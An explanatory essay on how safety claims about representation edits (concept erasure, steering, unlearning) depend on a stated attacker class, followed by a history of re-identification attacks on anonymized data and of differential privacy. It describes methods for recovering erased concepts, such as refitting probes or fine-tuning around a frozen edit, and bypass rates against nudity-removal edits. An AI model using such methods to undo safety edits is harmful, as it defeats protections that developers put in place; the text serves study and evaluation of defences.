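# Adversary classes for safety claims about representation edits

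## Representation edits and the attackers a claim about them names

A representation edit changes a neural network's internals so that some concept, fact or behaviour is no longer available in them. Much of the early work aimed to stop classifiers from relying on gender or race, or to find out which information a network depends on. Developers now also use such edits for safety, for instance to keep an image generator from producing nudity. After an edit, someone with a better tool, a hint from elsewhere or a copy of the weights may still recover a target that others cannot, though people tend to say the edit "removes" it. A claim that an edit makes a model safer is therefore a claim about some set of attackers, called its adversary class, and readers need to know that class to understand the claim.

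A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights and outputs a new list. The numbers are called activations, and the full list (a vector) that a layer computes for an input is its representation of that input. In this literature, a concept is any attribute that people can label, such as the gender of the person a text describes, the part of speech of a word or whether a face wears glasses. To find out whether a representation carries a concept, researchers train a probe, a separate and usually small classifier that predicts the label from the representation.

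In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used some 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 occupations. They ran the texts through the language model BERT and trained probes to predict gender from the resulting vectors. The probes were right 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender.

### Three kinds of edit

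Concept erasure tries to make a labelled attribute unpredictable from the representation while leaving the rest alone. Saillenfest and Lemberger wanted vectors that still encode an occupation, such as nurse or surgeon, but not gender. Their strongest edit reduced the probes' accuracy on gender to 54.1%, close to chance, but it also reduced accuracy at predicting occupation from 80% to 54%.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model runs, to change its behavior. The simplest method is to average a layer's activations over polite replies, subtract the average over rude ones, and add the difference whenever the model should be polite. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any method that produces the representation an input would have had if its concept had been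 different.

Unlearning usually edits weights to remove knowledge or the influence of particular training data. For example, when a user withdraws consent, a developer may want a face recognition model to behave as if that user's photographs had never been in the training set. Retraining from scratch without them would achieve this, but few developers can afford it. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) distinguishes unlearning from concept erasure, which removes an attribute that many examples share, whereas unlearning removes whole examples or classes. The categories are not sharply separated, though, since the paper's own unlearning method transforms a late layer's representation and leaves the weights unchanged.

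### What the claim says

Nearly every safety claim about such an edit fits one form:

For every attacker A in the class C, advantage(A) ≤ ε.

Advantage is how much better the attacker does than a stated baseline. In the biographies, the probes had an advantage of 45.9 percentage points before the edit and 0.6 after it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives a version in terms of information, which is how much the best predictor in a family V can reduce its expected log loss by using the edited representation instead of ignoring it. If the reduction is below ε, the edit guards the concept against V. Guardedness is the strict case, in which the reduction is zero and no predictor in the family beats a constant guess.

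If C lies inside a larger class C′, a claim about C′ covers everyone in C, and the reverse does not hold. The largest advantage in a class can only rise or stay put as attackers join it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make the same point about defences for image classifiers: robustness to an attacker who knows the whole model implies robustness to one who does not, but not the other way round. (This orders claims only at equal ε. A wide class with a loose bound and a narrow class with a tight one are simply different claims.)

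A safety claim that covered the widest class of attackers would be false, because an attacker without limits can flip bits in the weights, and no edit survives that. Carlini and colleagues treat the attacker class as part of the defence, since a claim without one is often either impossible to refute or trivially refuted. They hold critics to the stated class as well. An attack from outside it may show that the defence is of little use, but it does not refute the claim.

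A claim about every attacker in C is also much harder to establish than a claim about every attacker we tried. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the largest advantage in the class. The claim needs an upper bound, which failed attacks do not provide, although failures by skilled people who tried hard are some evidence. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary that learned to predict the author's demographic attributes while the classifier was trained to make it fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gap when it used adversarial training as a baseline for removing gender from BERT. The training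 adversaries ended close to chance, but new ones predicted gender correctly more than 99% of the time.

Leaving out a whole attack can likewise make an edit look much safer than it is. *BARRIER* (2026) compares edits meant to stop an image generator from producing nudity. One of them, AdvUnlearn, let through 3.4% of attempts under one published attack, none under a second and 66.3% under a third.

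This mistake is possible even with a class as small as "linear probes". In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) fitted two linear probes to the same erased image features. One scored about 51%, which is chance. The other, fitted by a different algorithm, scored between 83% and 96%. The difference came from rounding error and disappeared at higher numerical precision, but an evaluator who had run only the first probe would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

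A claim about "all" adversaries may also cover only some of them. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, write that the goal of erasure is "protection against all adversaries", but the adversaries they treat are functions of the erased representation, which excludes someone who retrains the network.

### Five parts of an adversary class

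Security researchers commonly describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues do this, as does NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For representation edits, "capabilities" combines things that can vary independently in practice, so it helps to ask five questions: what can the attacker compute, what does it know, which parts of the system can it access, what resources can it use, and what counts as success?

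An attacker's computing ability is the family of functions it may apply to whatever it sees, which may be linear functions, small neural networks or any function at all. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the erasure method of that name, points out that a representation could in the worst case hold a concept in encrypted form. An attacker with unlimited computing power could then recover the concept, but no realistic attacker could.

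An attacker's knowledge covers the model, the edit and anything learned elsewhere. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) tests its edits against a static adversary, who knows nothing about the model or the method, and an adaptive one, who knows both, including the model's weights. The gap between them can be very large. Suppose an edit shrinks the direction that carries a concept to a tenth of its size. An attacker who does not know this and keeps using an old probe may do badly, while one who refits the probe gets weights ten times larger and can read the concept as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves the general result for edits that shrink directions without deleting them. Carlini and colleagues reasonably regard resistance to an attacker who does not know about the defence as a bare minimum.

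The usual levels of attacker access are outputs, activations and weights. *SafeRedir* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only send an image generator any prompt and see the resulting picture. This assumption suits a hosted service, but a safety claim based on it provides little assurance about a model whose weights anyone can download. Read and write access need separate entries because a person may be able to read every weight of a deployed model but alter none of them. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) builds this distinction into its definitions. The timing of access also needs to be included, since an attacker may get access only after the edit or may have kept a copy of the model from before it.

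An attacker's resources include labelled examples, queries, training steps and computer time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort separately from knowledge and from limits on what the attacker may change. Either kind of limit protects a model only to the extent that it can be enforced. In one of Sharma and Khattar's attacks, an attacker who could alter the network's internal features by 10% on average recovered about 91% of the target accuracy above chance, compared with 25% for an attacker limited to 1%. But nobody can enforce the 1% limit on someone who has downloaded the model, and Sharma and Khattar call such a limit "an evaluation budget, not a defense".

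The choice of success measure can reverse a ranking of edits. Saillenfest and Lemberger scored each edit by a probe's accuracy and by its description length, which is roughly the effort the probe needs to reach its performance. Their strongest edit beat an older method, FaRM, on accuracy (54.1% to 58.8%, lower is better) but lost to it on description length (194 kilobits to 237, higher is better). So an edit that leaves less information for a determined attacker may make what remains easier to extract. A probe's success also doesn't amount to misuse. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* measures how well new probes can predict a concept after erasure, and cautions that lower scores show neither that the information is absent nor how the model will behave.

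Cryptography offers an example of a class with all of this written down. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) deals with deleting entries from the memory store of an AI agent. Its attacker sees all encrypted storage, backups and logs at all times, but does not see the secret keys before the deletion request. Afterwards it gets everything, including the current keys. It succeeds if it learns anything about the deleted entries or about others derived from them. The working memory at the moment of deletion, side channels and the model's weights are out of scope, so the claim does not cover facts the model has memorised in its weights. Few papers on representation edits make it this easy to tell what their claims cover.

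### The person and the later layers

In this literature, "adversary" can mean either a person who wants to extract information or the layers after the edit, which may still use what the edit supposedly removed. In the second case, the edit can fail even if nobody intends harm. For example, if a hiring model's later layers can still infer gender, its decisions can still depend on gender.

People confuse the two partly because a probe stands in for both. *LEACE* argues that if no predictor in a family can predict the concept better than a constant guess, then the network cannot use the concept either, "at least if V is expressive enough relative to M", where V is the family and M the network. That condition matters because later layers are nonlinear, so a guarantee against linear probes does not by itself stop them from using the concept. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues therefore advise feeding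 linearly erased vectors only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer. Even then, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show that when the last layer chooses among more than two labels, its choices can reveal the concept again.

Linear edits do still affect deep networks. When Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech before every layer of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. The later layers had evidently been relying on the erased information. *LEACE* does not establish whether they would learn to work around the edit if training continued with it in place.

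Each adversary has capabilities the other lacks. The later layers have access to every activation, but their weights are fixed and they have no outside knowledge. A person at a chat window may know a great deal and can try again later, but sees only outputs.

### One edit, three claims

A small example, adapted from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, shows how much the adversary class matters. Suppose a layer computes three numbers for each biography, and the four cases below are equally common. The third number encodes gender directly, and the edit sets it to zero.

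| First number | Second number | Third, before the edit | Third, after the edit | The biography describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | a woman |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | a man |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | a man |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | a woman |

The first claim, that no linear probe has any advantage when judged by squared error, is true with ε equal to zero. After the edit, the average vector is (0, 0, 0) for both women and men, and *LEACE* proves that when the averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower squared error than a constant one. The definition of success still matters, because when judged by accuracy, a linear rule that answers "woman" only when the first two numbers add up to more than 1 is right in three cases out of four.

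The second claim, that no function of this layer has any advantage, is false because multiplying the first two numbers gives the right answer every time. Real vectors behave much the same way. After Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues erased gender from a standard set of word vectors, a linear classifier scored close to 50%, but a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units scored above 90%.

Claim three is that nobody can get the concept back by fine-tuning, that is, by training the model further. This is also false, and a stronger edit to the layer would not necessarily make it true. Zeroing all three numbers would make claim two true but the layer useless. The biography would still contain the word "she", and someone who holds the weights could delete the edit or train the network around it. Sharma and Khattar tested the harder attack, training around an edit that is frozen in place, on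 an image classifier. Ten training steps brought accuracy on the erased distinction to 91.7%, and the model recovered about as fast as one that had never had the edit. For the linear claim, they propose the wording "guarded under the evaluated attacker class", which they consider more precise than "removed".

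## How background knowledge broke anonymized records

Attackers who knew more than expected have a longer record of breaking data privacy claims than of breaking claims about representation edits. For decades, hospitals, schools and companies have shared records about individuals after deleting names and addresses, assuming that nobody could then tell whose records they were. A linkage attack tries to identify those individuals by matching the records to an outside source that includes names.

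### k-anonymity and the attacker it assumes

The best-known defence against linkage is k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati first proposed in 1998 and Sweeney set out in *k-Anonymity* (2002). The data holder first lists the columns that an attacker could also find elsewhere, such as birth date, sex and postal code. Together these columns form the quasi-identifier. The holder then coarsens or deletes values in them until every remaining combination appears in at least k rows. The other columns, such as the diagnosis, stay as they are.

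These rows come from Sweeney's example, in which k is 2 and the quasi-identifier is every column except the medical problem. The ZIP codes (US postal codes) are missing their last digit.

| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214∗ | short breath |
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214∗ | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213∗ | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213∗ | hypertension |
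| White | 1964 | m | 0213∗ | chest pain |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213∗ | obesity |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213∗ | short breath |

Someone looking for a black man who was born in 1965 and lives in ZIP code 02141 finds two rows and cannot tell which is his. The guarantee covers only an attacker who knows the listed columns and nothing else, and it protects only against singling out a row. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* accordingly defines quasi-identifiers as the columns "that we assume the attacker knows".

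Sweeney's k-anonymity paper formally assumes that the data holder can identify which columns also appear in outside sources, and it aims mainly at known attacks. Sweeney concedes that the holder "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows", and suggests contracts and policies to cover the gap. K-anonymity therefore had a clearly stated adversary class, but it was unclear whether anyone could correctly list the columns that an adversary could find elsewhere.

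### The governor's hospital record

The case that made linkage famous dates from the mid-1990s. The Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred attributes for each medical visit. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that the records included those of the governor, William Weld, and that Weld lived in Cambridge. For 20 dollars she bought the city's voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six voters had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She then used his birth date, sex and ZIP code to find his medical record. From census data, she estimated that this combination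 would probably single out 87% of Americans.

The epidemiologist Barth-Jones later challenged the match in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). The voter list held 54,805 people, but Cambridge had about 99,000 residents, so another man with Weld's birth date could have lived in the same ZIP code without registering to vote, and the hospital record could have been his. Census figures suggest that the ZIP code had between 150 and 175 men of Weld's age, which by Barth-Jones's calculation left only a 62% to 66% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday. In his view, news reports confirmed the match. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could check these details against the record, so the voter list was unnecessary.

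The percentages are too low because they count registered men as possible matches, though the voter list had already ruled them out. Barth-Jones estimates elsewhere in the paper that 35% of Cambridge's adults were missing from the list. If the same share of men was missing, and only they could have matched Weld, the chance that he was unique rises to about 85%. His identification was still not certain, so the objection holds in a weaker form.

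Sweeney's answer is known only second-hand, from Oram (2012), *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*. She replied that she had not needed to know anything about Weld's medical history, and that birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for most Americans. A later estimate by Philippe Golle lowers the share from 87% to 63%. Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, add that the attack needed three facts about Weld, not a complete list of residents, and an attacker could have found those facts elsewhere if Weld had not been registered to vote. Khaled El Emam, who researches de-identification and runs a company that sells it, complained to Oram that nobody had ever fully documented the attack. Sweeney's own paper describes it in only a couple of paragraphs.

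In one respect, Barth-Jones's account is worse for k-anonymity than Sweeney's. If the date of admission, the tests and the diagnosis identified Weld, then the identifying columns were medical. A data holder would normally leave those columns off the list of quasi-identifiers and treat them as secrets to protect.

### Two repairs that kept the list

The third and fourth rows of the table above show a different weakness. Someone who knows a black woman born in 1965 in that area can learn her diagnosis without being able to tell which row is hers, because both list hypertension. In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to prevent this. Its simplest form requires every group of matching rows to contain at least l different values in the sensitive column. This also hinders an attacker who can rule values out. In the first two rows, an attacker who knows that a man has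 no trouble breathing can conclude that he has chest pain. With l different values, the attacker would have to exclude l − 1 of them.

A group whose members have different diagnoses can still reveal a lot about them. Suppose 2% of the patients in a table have HIV, but in one group of ten, five do. The group is 2-diverse, yet anyone who can place a neighbour in it can raise their estimate of the neighbour's chance of having HIV from 2% to 50%. A group may also hold three different diagnoses that are all cancers, which reveals that everyone in it has cancer. In 2007, Ninghui Li, Tiancheng Li and Suresh Venkatasubramanian proposed t-closeness to prevent these attacks. It requires the distribution of the sensitive column in every group to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. An attacker who places someone in a group then learns little beyond what the table shows about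 everybody. But a smaller t also makes the table less useful. At t = 0 it would show no relation between, say, age and disease, which is often what researchers want to study.

Both repairs improve protection within a group, but they don't help if the attacker can tell the group's rows apart using a column missing from the list.

### Film ratings as identifiers

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how customers would rate films. It published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. Netflix told customers on its website that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't find them reliably in the data.

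In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) considered an attacker who knows a few films that a subscriber has seen and roughly how and when the subscriber rated them. Their algorithm scores every record in the data. For each film the attacker knows about, a record gets more points the closer its rating and date are to the attacker's information. These points are weighted by one divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated the film, so rarely rated films count more than popular ones. If the best score exceeds the second best by at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, the algorithm returns a match. Otherwise, it returns no match. Because the points add up, an error in the attacker's information lowers the right record's score but does not eliminate the record.

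An attacker needed very little background knowledge to single out a record. Eight ratings were enough for 99% of the records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. The attack was harder without dates, but six correct ratings out of eight still identified 84% of subscribers when the films were outside the 500 most rated. To check for false matches, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again, and it usually found no match.

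A simplified version of one of their proofs shows why the numbers are so small. Suppose every wrong record agrees with the target on fewer than half of the target's ratings, and the attacker knows m of those ratings, picked at random. The probability that a given wrong record fits all m is below 1/2^m, so with N records, the probability that any wrong one fits is below N/2^m. For the Netflix data, 26 ratings bring this under 1%, and doubling the number of subscribers would require only one more. Real subscribers are easier to tell apart than this assumes. For most of them, every other record overlaps with theirs on less than half of the films that either person has rated. Narayanan and Shmatikov call such data sparse, since each person fills in only a few of its thousands of columns.

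Sparse data leaves the data holder with no sensible list to write. A single film is a poor identifier, because hundreds of subscribers have usually given it the same rating, so nobody checking column by column would call it one. But almost any handful of films will do, and the handful differs from one attacker and one victim to the next. One attacker has chatted with a colleague by the water cooler, another has read someone's blog. The holder could put every column on the list, but then each subscriber would need at least k − 1 others with identical entries for thousands of films, and reaching that would destroy most of what makes the data worth publishing. (Netflix had not tried. The published data was not k-anonymous for any k above 1, and in two records that Narayanan and Shmatikov checked with their owners, at most 1 of 306 and 5 of 229 ratings differed from the originals.)

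They also tried the attack with real outside information: the public ratings of a few dozen people on the film website IMDb. Two of these people each matched a Netflix record, which scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up in one case and 15 in the other. For nearly everyone else, the gap was at most 2 standard deviations. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to occur by chance. One of the records contained ratings of political and religious films, and of films with gay themes, that the person had not posted on IMDb.

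### When every column is on the list

For smaller tables, putting every column on the list remains an option. No column is then left over as the sensitive one, so l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to plain k-anonymity. Defenders and critics alike had taken for granted that k-anonymity would protect people in this case. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that it may not, using an attack called downcoding that partly undoes the coarsening. The following example of his, with k equal to 3, shows what the attack returns. (It omits a third column, on COVID status.)

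| Original row | Published row | Row after downcoding |
|---|---|---|
| 91010, $125k | 9101∗, $75–150k | 91010, $125–150k |
| 91011, $105k | 9101∗, $75–150k | 9101∗, $100–125k |
| 91012, $80k | 9101∗, $75–150k | 9101∗, $75–150k |
| 20037, $50k | 20037, $0–75k | 20037, $0–75k |
| 20037, $20k | 20037, $0–75k | 20037, $0–75k |
| 20037, $25k | 20037, $0–75k | 20037, $25k |

Another of Cohen's examples shows how an attacker can get the third column from the second. A table has four people and two yes-or-no columns, "old" and "rich". One person is old and rich, one is old and not rich, and two are neither. Blanking out the "rich" entry for the two old people is enough to make the table 2-anonymous. But an attacker who sees the two blanks can infer that the entries differ, because there would have been no need to hide them if they were the same. The attacker then knows that one of the old people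 is rich and the other is not, and can fill in both blanks.

The leak comes from the anonymizer's effort to keep the data useful. Cohen assumes that it coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, state and country, and no more than necessary. He proves that for some kinds of data and some hierarchies, every such anonymizer is vulnerable to downcoding, in which an attacker undoes some of the coarsening. In one theorem, the data falls into fairly natural clusters, and the attacker recovers more precise values for at least three-eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records. In the other, which needs more contrived data, the attacker almost always recovers every record in full. Earlier attacks, such as those behind t-closeness, had shown only that a table can meet the definition and still leak information.

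Unlike linkage, downcoding requires no facts about anyone in the table. It may still require some outside knowledge, because the theorems allow the attacker to know the distribution the data came from. Cohen knew of no anonymization software guaranteed to coarsen data as little as possible, and he did not test the attack on real packages.

In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data*, Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues (2025) make both criticisms of downcoding and present an attack that avoids them. Their combinatorial refinement attack uses only the published table, the value of k and the hierarchies. It targets ARX, a free program popular in health research, in a mode that coarsens some groups of rows more than others. ARX looks for the least coarse setting that puts at least k rows together, sets those rows aside and repeats with the rest.

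Suppose k is 3 and ARX publishes a group of three patients with the age range 1 to 50, when it could also have used 1 to 25 or 26 to 50. The three cannot all be 25 or younger, or all 26 or older, because ARX would then have used the narrower range. So each half contains one or two of them. Where the ranges of two groups overlap, any patient in the overlap must belong to the group ARX formed first, and the attacker can usually tell which group came first from how coarse the groups are. The attacker writes these deductions as linear constraints, and a solver lists every arrangement of patients that satisfies them.

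Chhillar and colleagues tried this on records from free clinics for uninsured people and refugees, and on a US dataset about hospital costs. The attack reduced the number of possible contents of a group by an average factor of between 7 and 39,000, depending on the settings. They count any reduction as a success, but the number of remaining possibilities is still enormous. In the hospital data with four columns and k = 7, the average fell from about 6 × 10^30 to about 6 × 10^27. The attack identified nobody, but it showed that the values inside a published range are not all equally possible. The ARX developers have added a warning to their documentation.

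### Does expert work hold up?

Defenders of de-identification say that the famous attacks succeeded against data that nobody had prepared properly, and they have a point about Weld. Since 2003, US health privacy rules under HIPAA have offered two ways to de-identify records. An expert can certify that the risk of re-identification is very small, or the data holder can follow Safe Harbor, which requires removing a fixed list of details and allows keeping at most the year of a birth date and the first three digits of a ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that in Safe Harbor data, Weld would share his birth year, sex and shortened ZIP code with 7,299 other people.

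He also cites the defenders' best test, in which a US government health agency asked a team of statisticians in 2011 to attack about 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor standard, using a commercial database that included names. The hospitals checked the suspected matches and found that two were correct. In slides from the Future of Privacy Forum (2016), Barth-Jones counts four people re-identified out of 1.25 million across the attacks on Weld, AOL search logs and Netflix.

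That total is misleading because nobody tried to identify 1.25 million people. In the Netflix case, the researchers looked for a few dozen people, found two, and warned readers not to infer a success rate from that. Narayanan and Felten compare this kind of counting to declaring a car's security system safe because someone has hacked only one car in a million. The 2011 test is much better evidence because the team attacked the whole dataset, but it tested only one attacker, who had a commercial database and no personal knowledge of the patients.

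An attacker who reads the local newspaper does better. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues collected news stories that named people taken to hospital after accidents in Maine and Vermont, then looked for those people in the states' hospital data. Even after reducing the data to the Safe Harbor standard, they matched 8 of 244 people in Maine and 5 of 47 in Vermont to a single record. They did not check these matches with the patients. For an earlier Washington State study that used the same method, a reporter did check with patients and found the matches correct. People who make the news are easier to find than most, so these rates do not apply to patients in general, but they do apply to anyone whose neighbours or employer know as much as a newspaper would print.

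Safe Harbor is a checklist, however, and the defenders' claim was about experts. Cohen tested that claim on data from EdX, an online learning platform founded by Harvard and MIT. To comply with US student privacy law, a team that included professors with expertise in privacy had made the records of 476,532 students 5-anonymous and applied l-diversity to the final grades. The team's list of identifying columns included gender, birth year, country, courses taken and forum posts, but not certificates of completion, even though EdX was then working with LinkedIn so that students could show their certificates on their profiles.

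Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools and searched for 135 students whose certificates, with at most one demographic detail, made them unique in the data. He found three. Matching them to their EdX records revealed that each had enrolled in another course and not finished it. He is 90% to 95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them because an ethics board did not allow him to contact the students. The data did not meet its own standard, because the list of courses alone was unique for 245 students, probably after a later processing step deleted other students' rows. The team had also protected some columns only separately, a weakness that attacks on combined releases exploit. Someone who knew all the listed columns could have singled out at least 9,125 students. Harvard and MIT quickly replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one but could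 not recall the copies already downloaded.

Three probable matches are enough to refute the claim that nobody has broken expert work. They don't show how often experts fail, and probably no single number could. El Emam's team prepared the insurance records for the Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict patients' future health, and estimated the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. The organizers asked Narayanan to attack the same data. He thought El Emam's team had done as well as anyone could, and he knew of no public database that would allow a large-scale attack. But the team had assumed that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's medical events, such as a heart attack before a broken arm. Narayanan assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and he estimated the probability to be as high as 12.5%.

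## Combined releases, and why differential privacy covers every attacker

A data holder cannot know what other organizations will later publish about the same people, even if it guesses everything outsiders know today. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, showed that two tables can each be k-anonymous and still reveal a patient's diagnosis to someone who compares them. They called this a composition attack and explained why differential privacy, a different kind of guarantee, withstands it.

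### Two hospitals and one patient

In their example, two hospitals in the same city publish discharge records. The first hospital's table is 4-anonymous and the second's is 6-anonymous. Alice is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has recently visited both hospitals, and her employer knows all this. Only one group of rows in each table fits her.

| Hospital | ZIP code | Age | Conditions in the group |
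|---|---|---|---|
| First | 130∗∗ | under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| Second | 130∗∗ | under 35 | AIDS, tuberculosis, flu, tuberculosis, cancer, cancer |

Either table alone leaves the employer with at least three possible diagnoses, but only AIDS appears in both. Both tables satisfied k-anonymity, and neither hospital could have prevented the leak without knowing what the other would publish.

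The attack works whenever the tables list exact diagnoses and the attacker can tell which group a person belongs to. Methods based on k-anonymity list exact diagnoses because researchers want them. Finding the right group is usually easy. Even when a method published only group averages, such as average age, picking the group with the closest averages was right about 70% of the time.

Ganta and colleagues measured how often this happens in two census datasets, Adult with 30,162 people and IPUMS with 70,187. From each they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymized the samples separately and treated occupation as the secret. With k equal to 5, comparing the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It narrowed the occupation to at most four possibilities for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. The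 results probably differ partly because Adult has only 14 occupations and IPUMS has 247. In Adult, a large group may contain nearly all 14, so comparing two such groups rules out very few.

These figures assume an attacker who knows every column except occupation, knows who is in both samples and always finds the right group. Larger values of k also reduced the damage. The two repairs to k-anonymity (l-diversity and t-closeness) helped somewhat but made the groups much larger. In IPUMS with k equal to 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 under l-diversity and about 1,300 under t-closeness. Many people in that test were still exposed, because two varied lists of occupations can easily have only one occupation in common.

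Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the methods, whose designers never meant them for independent releases. That is fair, but hospitals do publish independently, so the methods don't protect Alice.

### A guarantee about the algorithm

K-anonymity is a property of a published table. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a property of the algorithm that produces the output, and that algorithm has to use randomness. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

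Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

So replacing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

For example, a technique used in surveys about illegal or embarrassing behaviour meets the definition. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have done what the survey asks about say "yes" three-quarters of the time, and everyone else says it a quarter of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" proves little, but the researcher can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If a share p of people have done it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

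For counts, the usual method is to add random noise. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman in a census. The data contain 523 women of her age, or 522 if her record is replaced with someone else's. Anyone who knows about the other 522 can learn Jessie's age and sex from the exact count. The census office could instead add Laplace noise, which has a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|) at x. Changing the true count by one would then change the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

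A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The δ term permits rare outputs that break the ratio bound, so δ has to be very small for the guarantee to mean anything. For example, an algorithm could pick one of n people at random and publish that person's name and entire record. Changing Alice's record affects the output only if the algorithm picks her, which has probability 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, find that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below roughly ε²/n. For a million people and an ε of 0.1, that threshold is one in a hundred million.

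### What happens after the release

Attackers rarely stop at reading a published number. They run it through software, compare it with a voter list or feed it to a model. Differential privacy survives all of this, a property known as post-processing immunity, and the proof takes a few lines. Let f be anything the attacker computes from the output, let S be a set of possible conclusions, and let T be the set of outputs from which f reaches a conclusion in S. Then

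Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S].

The middle step is the definition applied to T. If f makes random choices, the argument works for each possible outcome of those choices, and therefore on average. The proof holds however long f takes to run, and even if f includes the whole Cambridge voter list. The only requirement is that f does not consult the original data again.

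A second release about the same people does use the data again, so it needs a separate rule. If one release is ε₁-differentially private and another is ε₂-differentially private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. When the noise in the releases is independent, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply and their exponents add. If Alice's two hospitals had each published noisy statistics with an ε of 0.5, any pair of outputs would be at most e^0.5 × e^0.5 ≈ 2.7 times as probable with her real records as with other records in their place. Ten such releases would bring the total ε to 5 and the factor to about 148. The rule also holds when someone chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first.

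By the same reasoning, the guarantee extends to small groups, though it is weaker. Changing the records of a household of four means changing one person's record four times, so the guarantee for the household is 4ε. As *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) points out, all these properties hold for any algorithm that satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Each hospital can therefore limit its own contribution to the leak without knowing what the other publishes.

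### What an attacker can conclude

The definition concerns the probabilities of outputs, whereas Alice cares about what her employer will believe. Kasiviswanathan and Smith connect the two. They represent an attacker's background knowledge as a probability for every possible database, which can reflect gossip, a voter list or the exact records of everyone except Alice. The attacker updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing the output. Kasiviswanathan and Smith then compare the updated probabilities with those the attacker would have reached from the same output if the algorithm had run with a default value in place of Alice's record.

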